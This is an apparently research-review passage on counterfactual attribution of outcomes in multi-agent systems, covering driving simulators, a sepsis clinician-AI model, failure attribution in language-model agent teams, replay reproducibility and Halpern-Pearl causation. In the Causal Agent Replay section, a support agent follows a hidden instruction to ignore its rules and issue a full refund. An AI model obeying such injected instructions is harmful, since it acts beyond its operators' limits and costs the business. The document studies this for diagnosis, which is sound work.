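Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) shows how simulated drivers can end up safer than the people they represent. The system first learns from recorded traffic, then is trained further with a penalty for collisions ten times as heavy as the penalty for straying sideways from the recorded path. During simulation, it also checks every predicted move, and if one would cause a collision, a separate planner tries to find a safer move. This produces orderly traffic for testing a robotaxi, but it combines letting drivers re-decide with making them drive safely. An investigator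 who used the system to judge whether a following driver would have braked would therefore get an optimistic answer.

Who is responsible can depend entirely on whether the other agents repeat their actions or respond. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a lane change that is safe if the neighbouring car slows down but causes a collision if it keeps its speed. The model predicts the neighbour's response and generates a video to match. In 623 comparisons with videos from five other models, people preferred its responses 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the responses look plausible, but not that they are correct, because both versions of the lane change look plausible. The model is trained only on how neighbours behaved after the car's actual movements, so nobody can check its predictions for movements the car didn't make.

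Pedestrians are harder still. Under nuPlan's rule, the girl in Santa Monica would run out at the same moment and place however the taxi approached. Li and colleagues instead model the decision to step into the road. The probability that a waiting pedestrian does so within a short time Δt is

1 − exp(−λΔt)

where λ depends on the gap to the most critical approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is giving way, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crossing, the distance to the kerb and the pedestrian's walking speed. They fitted the model to recorded pedestrians, except for the effect of giving way, which was too rare in the data and which they had to set by assumption. In their tests, simulated pedestrians set off earlier in 92% of cases when the car gave way.

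Under this model, driving the taxi more cautiously could have changed when the girl crossed as well as the taxi's speed. But the model describes people who weigh up the traffic before stepping out, so it may not apply to a nine-year-old hurrying between parked and queuing cars.

The choice of driver model can matter as much as the choice between replay and re-decision. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with a few vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, the outcome changed in about half of the runs, from collision to no collision or the reverse. Repeating the runs with the original traffic changed the outcome in only 5 or 6% of them. The replacement traffic was also sparser, so driver behaviour explains only part of the difference. They add that nobody has tested whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving. An investigator who relies on re-decision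 should therefore try several plausible models of each driver and report whether the verdict changes.

### Replay and re-decision in one analysis

Developers sometimes keep replay deliberately. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a car among replayed vehicles because its reward compares the car with the original driver's path, which would no longer be a valid reference if the traffic changed. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports the most robust results from an equal mixture of replayed and reactive agents. These are practical compromises, but a careful mixture can also help explain an outcome by separating an action's direct effects from its effects through other agents' behaviour.

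Triantafyllou and colleagues motivate this with the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose a different recommendation would have saved the patient. It may have been a better treatment, or it may have been so obviously bad that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen something else, in which case the AI would deserve little credit for saving the patient.

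Let a be the recorded action and a′ the alternative. Let L be the later actions that all the agents, including the one whose action changes, took in the recording, and L′ the later actions they would have taken after a′. Y(a, L) is the recorded outcome, and Y(a′, L′) is the outcome if the agent takes a′ and everyone decides again. E denotes an average over the chance events that fit the recording.

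The total counterfactual effect compares full re-decision with the recording:

total effect = E[Y(a′, L′)] − Y(a, L)

The state-specific effect holds every later action fixed, so the change can reach the outcome only through the physical situation:

state-specific effect = E[Y(a′, L)] − Y(a, L)

The total agent-specific effect leaves the original action in place but gives everyone the later actions they would have taken after the alternative:

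total agent-specific effect = E[Y(a, L′)] − Y(a, L)

In the last of these, the agents respond to something that never happened. This would not occur in a real run, but it isolates the part of the effect that passes through their behaviour.

The state-specific and agent-specific effects often don't add up to the total effect. We can see why in the example of the two cars. Let Y be 1 if there is no collision of any kind and 0 otherwise, and treat the emergency stop as a single action by the front driver.

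| Front driver | Driver behind carries on | Driver behind brakes |
|---|---|---|
| carries on | 0 (recorded) | 0 |
| brakes | 0 | 1 |

If the front driver brakes and an attentive driver behind responds, nobody gets hurt, so the total effect is 1. The state-specific effect is 0, because the second car doesn't brake and runs into the first. The agent-specific effect is also 0, because the second car brakes while the first still hits the pedestrian. Both cars must brake to prevent harm, so the two effects don't add up to the total effect.

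*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* solves this by measuring the state's part in the opposite direction. Its reverse state-specific effect starts from the world in which everyone has re-decided, then undoes the original change while keeping the later actions:

reverse state-specific effect = E[Y(a, L′)] − E[Y(a′, L′)]

The decomposition theorem is then

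total effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

The theorem holds because the term E[Y(a, L′)] appears in both effects on the right and cancels, leaving the definition of the total effect. For the two cars, the reverse state-specific effect is 0 − 1 = −1, so the theorem gives 0 − (−1) = 1.

The sum is now correct, but how it divides the effect is open to question. It credits the whole benefit to the physical change and none to the driver behind, although the front driver's braking would have been useless without a response. An investigator could equally add the changes in the other order, and the calculation would still be exact. The front driver's braking alone would then contribute 0, and the response of the driver behind would contribute the entire 1. When an action and the response to it work only together, the theorem's order always credits their joint benefit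 to the state.

### Letting only some agents respond

The same idea can show which agents' responses mattered. In the agent-specific effect, only the agents in a chosen group N respond, while all the others repeat their original actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate this effect in four steps.

1. Infer the chance events from the recording, and draw one set of them that fits.
2. Simulate the run with the alternative action, let everyone re-decide, and note what each agent does.
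3. Simulate the run again with the same chance events and the original action. The members of N take the actions noted in step 2, and all other agents replay theirs.
4. Repeat with new draws, average the outcomes from step 3, and subtract the recorded outcome.

Step 2 is needed because the members of N may respond to the consequences of the alternative action rather than to the action itself. An investigator who only showed them the action would miss these responses. That simpler procedure is close to a standard method, path-specific effects, in which the analyst blocks some causal routes and leaves others open. Suppose the clinician ignores the AI's recommendations and looks only at the patient. If the analyst changes the recommendation without letting it affect the patient, the clinician never reacts, and the effect is always 0. But if the treatment had actually changed, the patient might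 have got worse, and the clinician would then have taken over.

Letting the treatment reach the patient fixes that problem, but the investigator can then find an effect through a clinician who accepts every recommendation, because the measurement also includes the treatment's direct effect. Simulating the full alternative first avoids both errors. The investigator takes the clinician's actions from a simulation in which the patient's condition changes, then measures their effect in a run where the AI's own actions stay as recorded.

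The effects of separate agents needn't add up to the effect of all of them together, for the same reason as before. Suppose the clinician's response alone would raise the patient's chance of survival by 0.1, the AI's alone by 0, and both together by 0.5. The separate effects account for only 0.1 of the 0.5. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* therefore uses the Shapley value, with v(N) as the agent-specific effect of group N:

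φ (clinician) = ½ (0.1 − 0) + ½ (0.5 − 0) = 0.3

φ (AI) = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2

These shares cover only the agents' responses. At this stage, nobody receives a share of the part that runs through the state.

### A failed treatment for sepsis

The main demonstration uses a simulated intensive-care patient. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, mechanical ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital sooner. The researchers gave the clinician an accurate model of how treatments work, but trained the AI on a slightly wrong one in which antibiotics are too effective and vasopressors not effective enough, so the clinician has a reason to override the AI.

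In one failed run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation in round 10. If the clinician had replaced ventilation with vasopressors, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. The recorded outcome was failure, which counts as 0, so the total effect is also 0.82.

| Route | Effect | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| through the later actions of the clinician and the AI | 0.374 | 45.6% |
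| through the patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |

If the clinician had still used ventilation in round 10, but the clinician and the AI had then acted as they would have after vasopressors, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.374. Nearly half of the benefit was therefore available without changing the round 10 decision. The AI's responses account for more of the 0.374 than the clinician's own later decisions do, which matters for blame if the clinician could not have foreseen those responses.

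Because of the order in the theorem, the 0.446 includes any improvement that depended on the new treatment and the new responses together. It isn't the state-specific effect, which is the benefit of giving vasopressors in round 10 and then changing nothing else.

The method also divides the state's part among time steps. For each later state, it measures how much of the uncertainty about the reverse state-specific effect would disappear if the investigator knew the chance events at that step:

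score of state k = (variance removed at step k / total variance) × reverse state-specific effect

In this run, nearly all the uncertainty disappeared at step 13, three steps after the decision, so that step is the one to examine most closely. This doesn't mean that step 13 caused most of the harm, because a step with a large but completely predictable effect would score 0. If nothing in the model is random, there is no variance to divide and the formula gives no breakdown.

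To see how general the problem of missing effects is, the researchers generated 600 failed runs with different levels of trust between the clinician and the AI. They then tried every possible alternative action and kept the 8,728 with a total effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always added up to it, as they do by definition. As trust rose, the clinician's average share fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted everything. This result is sensible, unlike that of the path-specific measure in the earlier paper, which gave such a clinician a positive effect.

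The earlier experiments also suggest that the other agents' responses often decide the outcome. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions with a total effect above 0.8 had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. An investigator who looked only at the total effect could easily credit the AI's alternative with a rescue that the clinician would have carried out. But both studies selected actions with large total effects, so the figures don't describe alternative actions in general.

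### An agent that only gives instructions

A second experiment shows an effect that the division among agents can miss. Two software actors collect objects in a grid and deliver them for a reward, while a language model, the Planner, gives them instructions. In the recorded run, both actors collect pink objects. In the alternative, the second actor disobeys and picks up a green one, and the Planner responds by sending it to the green delivery point. The total reward rises from 183 to 199 in the paper's example.

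The first actor behaves exactly as before, so it gets no share of the agents' part. The Planner also gets no share, although it changed its instruction and the second actor followed it. The method sets the second actor's later moves directly, so the Planner's new instruction has no further effect, and the second actor gets the whole share.

An agent that affects the outcome only by instructing others will therefore always score 0 for its responses. That is reasonable if the question is whose actions physically changed the result, but a manager who gives a disastrous order could get the same score. The investigator can recover some of this influence by changing the instruction. When the researchers changed the Planner's instruction to ask for the green object, the total effect was the same as before, and all of it passed through the second actor's response. So the zero in the first analysis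 doesn't show that the Planner's instructions were unimportant.

### What the decomposition takes for granted

The method needs the policy of every agent that responds and an assumption about how chance events carry over to the alternative. For this assumption, the researchers use noise monotonicity with a chosen ranking of the possible outcomes. They repeated the sepsis analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of rankings and reached similar conclusions. This supports the average patterns across thousands of actions, but the split between 0.374 and 0.446 in a single case could still depend on the ranking.

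Experiments can't remove the need for such an assumption. In principle, a hospital could estimate the average total effect of changing a treatment by trying both treatments on many similar patients. But Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average agent-specific effect is generally not identifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. An agent-specific effect combines the consequences of one action with people's responses to another, and no patient experiences that combination.

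Errors in the policies matter too. In the six-agent network simulation described earlier, each agent sometimes moves at random, with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3. Estimates made with probabilities that were wrong by up to 0.05 were still fairly accurate, especially for small effects. That is encouraging for software whose policy an investigator can inspect or run many times. For the driver behind the braking car, the policy is in effect a reaction time, and an error of a few tenths of a second can change whether the second collision happens in the alternative outcome.

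## Re-running systems of language-model agents from a recorded step

If the agents are language models, an investigator can often run them again to see how they would have acted in different circumstances. This isn't possible with a human driver, for example, when the question is how quickly they would have braked.

Suppose a team of language-model agents answers questions. An orchestrator plans the work and instructs the others, a web surfer fetches pages and files, and a coder analyses the data. After a wrong answer, the investigator can load the state saved at some step, change one message, action or tool result, and let the team continue. Each agent replays its recorded actions before the changed step and decides again what to do after it. Because the agents themselves make these decisions, the investigator doesn't need a separate model of how they behave.

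In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank re-running a system from a recorded step as stronger causal evidence than signs of progress in the log or traces of which information an agent used. They also warn that a text log may not be enough to restore the system's state, because the software may have hidden state, an agent may have done something irreversible, or an outside service may have changed since the recording.

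### The decisive error

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents asked which region sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. The team wrongly answered "North". A small language model given the log attributed the failure to the coding agent, whose program had hit an error at step 6. But the failure had started at step 2, when the web-surfing agent fetched a file with the wrong date.

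Researchers call the search for such a step failure attribution. Most of them use a definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs. Its target is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let R(τ, t, a′) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a corrected action a′ and re-running everything after it. For a failed run τ, the decisive error is at

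t* = the smallest t for which Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1

Only one agent acts at each step, so t* also picks out an agent. (The formula printed in *AgenTracer* has success and failure the wrong way round, but the algorithm applies the right test.)

The word "earliest" affects which error counts as decisive. In the rear-end collision, the decisive error is the lorry driver closing the gap, whereas Niu and colleagues' method gives the entire score to Naumov's uncle.

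The people who labelled the Who&When runs read the logs and discussed their disagreements. They didn't re-run anything, so each label is a prediction about an experiment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the labelled runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, for reasons that sometimes overlapped:

- In nine runs, the team had tried several plans in succession, each with its own mistake.
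- In five, two agents had gone wrong together. For example, an orchestrator told a web surfer to click a control that didn't exist, and the web surfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. A low score on Who&When can therefore be partly due to the labels.

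### Reading about a failure and testing its cause

The simplest way to automate attribution is to give a language model the transcript and ask which step was to blame. The best early methods found the labelled step in Who&When only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they can still only predict what would have happened if a step had been corrected.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a transcript can't show whether an error caused the failure or merely occurred in the same run. One earlier catalogue of failures lists poor verification as a type of failure but also reports that it is common in successful runs. They also note that even methods with a counterfactual definition often don't run the counterfactual. AgentLocate, for example, defines the decisive step by what correcting it would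 achieve, but has a model estimate this from the log.

Running the test gives better evidence, provided that the investigator can account for chance. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a second run can succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction.

### Causal Agent Replay, step by step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) builds its whole method around this randomness. Its main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To find out which step mattered, the investigator does the following.

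1. Record the exact input to every decision, including the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools and all earlier messages, together with each action and tool result.
2. Pick a step k and hold everything before it to the recording.
3. Intervene at step k. The investigator can draw the action again from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the message history, or switch to another model from that step onwards.
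4. Let the agent re-decide everything that follows, and repeat this many times.
5. Score every outcome, then compare the proportion of bad outcomes with the recorded result and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Shah attributes a failure using the first intervention in step 3, which draws the action again from the agent's own policy. Nobody therefore has to decide what the agent should have done. The result is an interventional prediction rather than a counterfactual one.

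Resampling one step also re-runs all the random steps after it, which Shah identifies as a confound. Suppose the support agent agrees to the refund 60% of the time and always goes through with it after agreeing.

| Step drawn again | Refund issued in the re-runs | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| decide on the refund | 60% | −40 points |
| issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
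| write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as the decision only because re-runs from that step also redo the decision, so comparing effect sizes can't distinguish the two. Shah instead chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, called the "point of commitment". Here that step is the decision, because resampling later steps no longer prevents the failure.

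Which step the rule selects depends on how many re-runs the investigator can do. Suppose the agent also has a 5% chance of backing out at the point of issuing the refund. If one of 20 re-runs from that step avoids the refund, a standard bootstrap interval includes zero and the rule still selects the decision. If five of 100 avoid it, the interval excludes zero and the rule selects the refund call, the mechanical step that Shah wants to avoid blaming, even though only the precision of the estimate has changed. Requiring a minimum effect size would help, but someone would have to choose it.

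Resampling the agent's response also can't reveal a fault that the agent repeats every time. If the agent agreed to the refund every time it saw the message, every row of the table would show 100% and no step would qualify. The investigator would then have to force a refusal or delete the hidden instruction, and so would again have to choose which replacement to use.

The decisive error is the earliest step that could rescue the run and the point of commitment is the latest, so they can also be different steps. In the rear-end collision, the decisive error is the lorry driver's and the point of commitment is the uncle's, provided that he would sometimes have driven on.

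Shah validated the method on two synthetic models with known causes. In a three-step model whose middle step decides the outcome, the method selected that step and found no significant effect after it. In the other model, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the earlier step re-runs both, which lowers the probability of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09, while redrawing the later step lowers it to 0.3. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to more than the total possible reduction of 0.91, and the point of commitment would be the later step alone. Shah therefore adds a Shapley estimate, which gives the steps 0.44 and 0.45.

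These results show that the calculations work when each step is a simple random draw, but not how often the method finds the right step in a real agent's run, where the steps are long texts and nobody has planted the step to be found. Shah's demonstrations also use mock tools, because a real refund tool would issue another refund on every re-run.

### Four other ways to alter a run

DoVer, a debugging tool, alters the orchestrator's plans and instructions. AgenTracer corrects actions one at a time to produce labelled examples, then trains a model to read transcripts. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects steps taken by a single agent. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, instead inserts faults into successful runs.

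| Source | What changes | What runs again | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | a plan or instruction from the orchestrator | the rest of the run, three times | 18–28% of re-runs succeeded on web tasks, 49% on maths |
| Zhang and colleagues | each action in turn, until a correction works; also faults inserted into successful runs | the rest of the run | the trained model found 21% of labelled steps in hand-built systems and 37–43% in automatically generated ones |
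| Bonagiri and colleagues | each step, with three proposed corrections | the rest of the run if software can execute it; otherwise a model predicts the result | 43% of failures repaired |
| *Who&When Pro* | one fault inserted into a successful run | the run after the fault | 12,326 labelled failures for testing other methods |

AgenTracer's percentages measure agreement with labels, while DoVer's and CausalFlow's measure successful repairs. The two kinds of percentage aren't comparable, because a method can repair a run without locating what first went wrong.

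In DoVer, a language model divides the log into separate attempts at the task, suggests what went wrong in each, and writes a new plan or instruction. The system then runs three times from the step where that change is made. Ma and colleagues call a suggestion validated if at least two re-runs succeed, and refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two re-runs but fewer than two succeed and the agents make little progress.

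On the harder of two sets of general web tasks, 16 of 99 suggestions were validated, five were partially validated, 21 were refuted and 57 were inconclusive. Many were inconclusive because the agents hadn't followed the new instruction. One web-surfing agent, told to jump to the end of an article, could scroll only one page at a time, so that run can't show whether reading the end would have helped. Even a refutation applies only to the change the investigator tried, and a better instruction at the same step might have worked.

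**AgenTracer** labels a failed run by having a language model propose a correction at the first step and re-running the system from there. If the system still fails, the search moves to the next step, and so on until a re-run succeeds. The published algorithm tries each correction only once, which makes it vulnerable to the confound that Shah describes. Suppose the real error is at step 5, and the agents would repeat it in only 60% of re-runs. A re-run would then have a 40% chance of succeeding after a pointless correction to any of the first four steps, so the search would stop too early 87% of the time.

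Zhang and colleagues' second source of labels is more reliable. They insert a fault into a successful run and keep the result if the run now fails. The two procedures together produced over 2,000 labelled runs, which the researchers used to train a small model. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, the model found the labelled step in 20.7% of Who&When's hand-built cases, compared with 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. That is a difference of about one case, since there are fewer than 60. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the automatically generated cases.

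**CausalFlow** counts a step as responsible if at least one of three corrections leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, but software ran the corrected code for only 201 of those repairs, all on the programming benchmark. A language model predicted or graded the result for the other 354. A manual check of 30 repairs on each of two web benchmarks supported 91% and 86% of those the checkers could judge, so the predictions were mostly right there.

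Bonagiri and colleagues also report a "precision" of 0.68 to 0.84 for the steps they hold responsible. They had no known causes to compare with, so they counted a step as correctly identified if some correction to it led to success. The method uses the same test to hold a step responsible, so the printed formula would always give 1. The reported figures must reflect some further check, but they still don't measure how often the method finds the true cause.

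The **Who&When Pro** benchmark repeats the beginning of a successful run exactly before inserting a fault. If the whole run were regenerated instead, the steps before the fault could differ from the recording. According to *ReCast* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, Who&When Pro keeps only faults that turn success into failure and covers 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error.

An investigator who inserts a fault knows where it is. But a system that succeeds only 80% of the time will fail after one in five harmless changes, and a single re-run can't show whether the change caused the failure. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than the mistakes agents make on their own.

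### Checking that the edit made the difference

Requiring more successes greatly reduces false positives. If a useless edit has a 20% chance of being followed by success, three tries will produce at least one success 49% of the time and at least two 10% of the time. This makes DoVer's threshold much stricter than CausalFlow's, although CausalFlow's three tries are different corrections and some of its re-runs involve little randomness.

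A better safeguard is to re-run from the same step without the edit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for conversations between a model and a user in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and regenerated the model's later replies. For the control, they kept the original reply but regenerated everything after it.

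In 219 such comparisons, drawn from 40 conversations with the model Qwen3-14B, the edit improved the result 57 times, worsened it 35 times and made no difference 127 times. The average gain over the control was 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging the edits by a single success would have made them look far more effective.

Setting a model's temperature to 0 is meant to make it always choose the most likely next word, but runs still need to be repeated. Li and colleagues used this setting throughout, yet when they ran 60 edits with large effects twice more, only 43 fell into the same class (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. Other edits might be more stable, because effects that were selected for being large are more likely than most to be partly due to chance.

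### Whether a restored run continues as the original did

All these methods also depend on restoring the state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent, so a language model's randomness couldn't affect the result. They saved 24 states partway through tasks in AgentCE-Bench, a test environment in which tools can fail at random. They restored each state and compared what happened next with the live run.

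Each saved state had a hash, a short code computed from its data. The restored copies had the same hash as the original, which would normally suggest that the restoration had worked.

| Comparison | Differed at a 5% tool-failure rate | Differed at a 20% tool-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| restored copy and live run | 9 of 24 states | 20 of 24 states |
| five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
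| restored copy with its random position saved, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored copies differed from the live run because the snapshot didn't record the program's position in its stream of random numbers. The program used this single stream, which the seed fixed in advance, to decide whether each tool call failed. By the time Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, the live run had used up part of the stream. The restored copies all started from the same wrong position, so they matched one another but not the live run. Saving the position removed every difference. So did repeating the recorded actions from the start, because this used up the right amount of the stream.

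The differences were about as frequent as they would be if chance had acted completely independently in each restored run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp put that expected frequency at 45% and 84% of states. The hash did not help because it covered only the data in the snapshot. In another environment, AppWorld, restoring the database files initially had no effect because the program kept using a version in memory, without giving an error message.

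None of the differences in AgentCE-Bench changed the final grade. The script retried failed calls until they worked, whereas a language model might give up or switch to another tool, so this is weak evidence that real agents' grades would also stay the same. The result does show that an investigator who checks only the final outcome can miss a faulty restoration.

Saving the random number generator's position means an investigator doesn't have to infer this part of the noise, an advantage over the icy junction example. But the advantage weakens once the alternative run departs from the recording. If an edited agent makes one extra tool call, that call uses the next random number, and every later call gets a different number than it otherwise would have. A harmless extra call could then turn success into failure. Averaging over many fresh draws avoids blaming an agent for this, but it no longer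 shows what would have happened with the random numbers from the recorded run.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should publish a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run with an unedited history. "Replay" here means continuing from a restored state, not repeating recorded actions. The reference has to be the live run or a separate reconstruction from the beginning, since comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the problem in AgentCE-Bench.

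What the certificate must show depends on the claim:

- For a claim about what would have happened in one particular run, the restored and reference runs should match step by step when they receive the same random numbers.
- For a claim about how often an edit prevents failure, the two sets of runs need only have similar results, within a margin chosen in advance. This requires repeated runs of both.

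The investigator should also introduce differences deliberately to check that the comparison detects them. In one such test, the hash caught all 45 single changes to saved data, but it could not have caught changes to data that the snapshot left out.

None of the methods above comes with such a certificate. Shah proposes a similar check, reporting how often a repeated decision matches the recorded one, but gives no figure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't applied their full standard to a language-model agent.

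An investigator may be unable to obtain the certificate for a particular run if the model runs on a provider's servers. Shah explains that even at temperature 0, a model's output can change with the number of requests the server processes together, because of small rounding differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent exact copies of three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted test was very small, and the service may have ignored the seed, but an investigator outside the company would face the same uncertainty.

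Comparing failure rates is still possible with a hosted model, but it takes many runs. If about half the runs fail, measuring the difference between restored and reference runs to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 190 runs of each. The provider must also still offer the model that failed. If it has updated the model without notice, the restored and reference runs could match perfectly while both differ from the original agent, as the copies in AgentCE-Bench did when they produced the same wrong continuation.

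### What a flipped outcome establishes

Even with a perfect restoration and enough re-runs, a change from failure to success shows only that the edit was sufficient in those conditions, and other edits may have been sufficient too. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which the model did worse than when it received the whole task at once, then tried replacing each earlier reply. At least one replacement improved the result in 151 conversations, and in 100 of those, replacements at several points did. These figures come from comparing single re-runs with the recording, so luck accounts for some of the improvements. Still, they make it hard to assume that each failure has one responsible step.

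The edit may also give an agent information that it didn't have. AgenTracer and CausalFlow both show the correct answer to the model that writes the corrections, with instructions not to reveal it. When Bonagiri and colleagues withheld the answer on a set of difficult search questions, the success rate of the corrections fell from 63% to 41%. Some steps therefore look responsible mainly because a model that had the answer could improve on them, which is a poor reason to blame an agent that didn't have it.

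The agent whose step is edited also doesn't have to be the one that made the mistake. In the infant-formula case, the team might have succeeded if the orchestrator had begun by telling the web surfer to check the date of every file. A search for the earliest sufficient change would then select the orchestrator's instruction instead of the web surfer's choice of file. More re-runs can't establish whether the orchestrator should have given such a basic instruction, because that depends on the division of work between the two agents.

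Sometimes the most useful change is to an agent's tools rather than to a recorded step. Ma and colleagues found, on examining their inconclusive cases, that the web surfer had no tool for jumping to the end of a page and couldn't read PDF files. After they added the tool and fixed the PDF handling, new instructions from the orchestrator could solve three of the cases. The original fault lay with the web surfer's developers, who don't appear in the log.

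## Identifying which actions caused the outcome

An investigator who knows several changes that would each have prevented a failure still needs a rule for deciding which recorded actions caused it. The usual rule, the but-for test, works poorly when two acts are each enough to produce the outcome.

Neither valve opening at the two-valve tank, for example, is a but-for cause by itself. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of an election that one candidate wins 11–0. Changing any single vote would not have changed the winner, so no voter passes the but-for test alone. Testing sets of actions helps, because the candidate would have lost if any six of the votes had gone the other way.

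But a set can include somebody who did nothing to bring about the outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) takes an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both throws are accurate, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw isn't a but-for cause. The two throws together are a but-for cause, so Billy's throw has the same status as Suzy's even though his rock never hit the bottle.

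### Repeating the test with some facts held fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2001 that extends the but-for test to cases like these. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern's modified version of 2015 is the simplest of the three. A set of actions X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The actions in X and the outcome all happened.
2. There are replacements for the actions in X, and a set W of other facts, such that the outcome would not have happened if the replacements had been made while the facts in W stayed as they were.
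3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Halpern calls the replacements together with the facts in W a witness, and each action in X part of a cause. If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary but-for test. Otherwise the test combines replay with re-decision, because any action in W stays as it was while everything outside W responds to the change.

Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not even part of a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws, and no choice of W changes that.

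Two acts that contribute in the same way remain a joint cause. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Whether each company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | A's dumping and B's dumping, separately |
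| 80 kg | A's dumping only |
| 50 kg | the two together |

B does the same thing in all three cases. Halpern acknowledges that the law would typically count B as contributing even at 80 kg, and suggests handling this with degrees of responsibility and blame.

The two earlier versions of the definition also let the investigator assign values to the facts in W that they never had, which produces odd results in elections. If a candidate wins 17–2, the two voters on the losing side are not causes of the victory. If there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, those two voters become causes, because some of the winner's supporters could have switched to the third candidate and made the two votes matter. The modified definition avoids this by keeping the facts in W at their values in the actual election.

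Its results still depend on which facts the model includes. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match there, and either would be enough to burn it down. In a simple model, the two together are a cause of the fire, but neither is a cause by itself. A more detailed model adds variables for whether the lightning alone, the match alone or both together started the fire. If the first two are held at their actual value, "no", then removing the lightning prevents the fire. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and so is the match, by the same reasoning. Halpern considers this a strength, because an investigator who includes such variables presumably cares how the fire started. But it also means that two investigators who agree on every event can disagree about the causes because one described the fire in more detail.

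### A poisoner and a bodyguard

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the modified definition to recorded runs with several agents, and restrict both X and W to the agents' actions. They therefore can't use Halpern's solution to the bottle example, which holds fixed whether Billy's rock hit, because that is not an action. If the two threw at the same moment, their throws are again a joint cause. The researchers' own objections concern agents who react to earlier events.

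In the first case, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin's policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. In the recorded run, the assassin poisons the water at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies.

If we cancel only the first poisoning, the assassin finds clean water and poisons it at the second chance. To save the victim, we have to cancel the first poisoning and also keep the assassin from acting later. The but-for cause is therefore the first poisoning together with the later decision not to poison, but it is absurd to count restraint as part of the cause of a poisoning. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this because it can hold the second action at its recorded value. With that action fixed, the victim survives if we cancel the first poisoning, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

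In the second case, a bodyguard has one dose of antidote and can put it in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. In the recorded run, the bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

The assassin's choice to poison the wine is a but-for cause of the death, because the antidote would have neutralised poison in the water. The bodyguard's choice is not a but-for cause, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. But under the modified definition, the investigator can hold the assassin's choice fixed. The victim would then have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, so the bodyguard's action is also a cause of death. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this unacceptable, because the bodyguard had no way to save the victim from an assassin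 who was watching.

### Comparing what the agents knew

They propose two requirements for any definition:

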